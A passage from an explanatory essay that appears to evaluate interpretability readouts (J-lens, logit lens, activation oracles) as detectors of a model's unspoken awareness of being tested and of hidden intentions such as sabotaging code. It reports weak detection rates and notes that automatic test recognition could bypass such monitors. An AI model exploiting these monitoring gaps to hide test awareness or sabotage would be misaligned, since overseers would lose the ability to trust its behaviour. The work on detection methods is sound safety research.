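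Such a score can easily mislead, as it does on BBH. The BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. At the first token of the prompt, the longer word lists scored 0.975 and the shorter list scored 0.022, which is an almost perfect separation in the wrong direction. Both readouts depended on the prompt's first word and had not detected awareness of an evaluation.

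The activation oracle's result is also weaker than it looks. When the best of 18 readouts was chosen in the same way for the original model, without the oracle's training, it reached a median of 0.580, so the training added little. Among the probes, a direction calculated from 16 pairs of prompts was the most effective for steering. Adding it to hidden states raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 5.0% to 40.8%. As a detector, it had a median AUC of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, so a direction can change a behaviour without predicting when the behaviour occurs naturally.

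Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably detects unspoken awareness, even in what they consider an easy setting. Their result comes from one model and one way of training it. The added training may also have turned the sign into an automatic response to test-like formats, which is the kind of processing that Gurnee and colleagues expect to bypass the J-space. That wouldn't make the J-lens a reliable detector, because a real model could also learn to recognise tests automatically. The comparison doesn't include circuits, sparse autoencoders or natural language autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better.

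### Leads or evidence?

A commenter on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* refers to its "expect false positives" framing. On this view, a readout suggests hypotheses, some of which will be wrong, and leaves out things the model uses. Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic in their invited commentary, where they call the J-space a covert deliberation space and consider such "mind reading" crucial for aligning models.

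The audits fit the cautious view better. "Murder" appeared before answers in which the model did no harm, and words about deception appeared before any training had rewarded cheating. "Fictional" is ambiguous too. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 play 40 characters, from a demon to a poet, and "fictional" or "disclaimer" often ranked in the top ten just before its answers, but not when the model played its usual role. An auditor who treats "fictional" as a sign that the model suspects a test would get false alarms from role-play.

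Even so, word directions can do more than suggest ideas, and *U-Space* uses them to estimate whether a model's answer is reliable. For each of four kinds of uncertainty, such as ambiguity or conflicting evidence, it averages the J-lens directions for words of doubt and subtracts the average for words of certainty. It then measures how the hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning aligns with these directions, and multiplies this alignment by the average uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions. Across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, the resulting score predicted errors better than established methods and transferred more reliably than estimators trained on labelled answers. Because the score includes next-token uncertainty, these results can't be attributed to the word directions alone.

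The two kinds of use differ because *U-Space* fixed its words in advance and tested the score against known right and wrong answers. A readout that has passed such a test can count as evidence for the property and kind of model tested. Until then, it is better treated as a lead to investigate.

### A first look at an unfamiliar model

Reading in words is the best place to start when someone wants a rough idea of what happens inside a large transformer, because there is no particular behaviour yet for a circuit to explain. The logit lens is enough for late layers, and in small models it may be enough for earlier layers. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens's median rank for GPT-2's own next token stayed between 1 and 43 in all 11 layers tested, while the J-lens's rank was in the thousands in early layers.

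For the middle layers, the researcher can next look for a published J-lens or fit one on ten prompts. Before using it on anything new, the researcher should try it on a few dozen questions with a known intermediate step, such as the one whose answer depends on "Mars". If "Mars" never appears, a word's absence elsewhere is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. It helps to fit a second lens on ten other prompts, because words that appear with only one lens are probably noise. It also helps to apply the lens to some unrelated text, because words that rank highly there too are not specific to the prompt of interest.

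### Explaining one behaviour

Suppose the same model completes "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is" with "yen". Reading "Japan" in the middle layers would suggest that the model identified the wrong country, while reading "Italy" would suggest that it identified the right country but retrieved the wrong currency. To test the first explanation, the researcher can swap "Japan" for "Italy" and see whether the answer changes to "euro", then make an edit of the same size along an unrelated direction as a control.

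If the question was only which step went wrong, the work can stop there. Repairing the error, or predicting which other prompts will trigger it, requires tracing where "Japan" came from with circuit analysis or an attribution graph. The readouts still save time, because a 12-token prompt gives 720 combinations of layer and position, and the search can begin just before the few where "Japan" first appears. When the readouts contain only fragments, a sparse autoencoder is worth trying if someone has already trained one for this model. An activation oracle can suggest further explanations, which need the same tests.

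### Claiming that a model lacks an intention

Suppose a developer wants to state that a model doesn't intend to sabotage code, and no suspicious word appears in its readouts. How strongly this supports the claim depends on how often the method detects such an intention when it exists. The evaluation-awareness test, which had an AUC of 0.717, gives a rough idea. If the scores with and without the sign followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with 10% false alarms would catch about 32% of real cases.

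Imagine 100 models, 10 of which have the intention, and a detector of this quality.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 models with the intention | 3 | 7 |
| 90 models without it | 9 | 81 |

Of the 88 models that pass, 7 have the intention, so a clean readout lowers the probability only from 10% to about 8%. A flag raises it from 10% to 25%, which is enough to justify a closer look, even though three-quarters of the flagged models are harmless. The readout is therefore more useful for deciding which models to investigate than for clearing them.

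A better detector would improve these numbers, but the developer would have to measure its detection rate on models trained to have the intention, preferably by several methods. Circuit analysis doesn't avoid the problem, because finding the circuit behind one behaviour doesn't rule out another mechanism elsewhere in the model. The developer can defensibly report which intentions the tests covered, how often the method found them in models known to have them, and how the model behaved when it had an opportunity to sabotage code.
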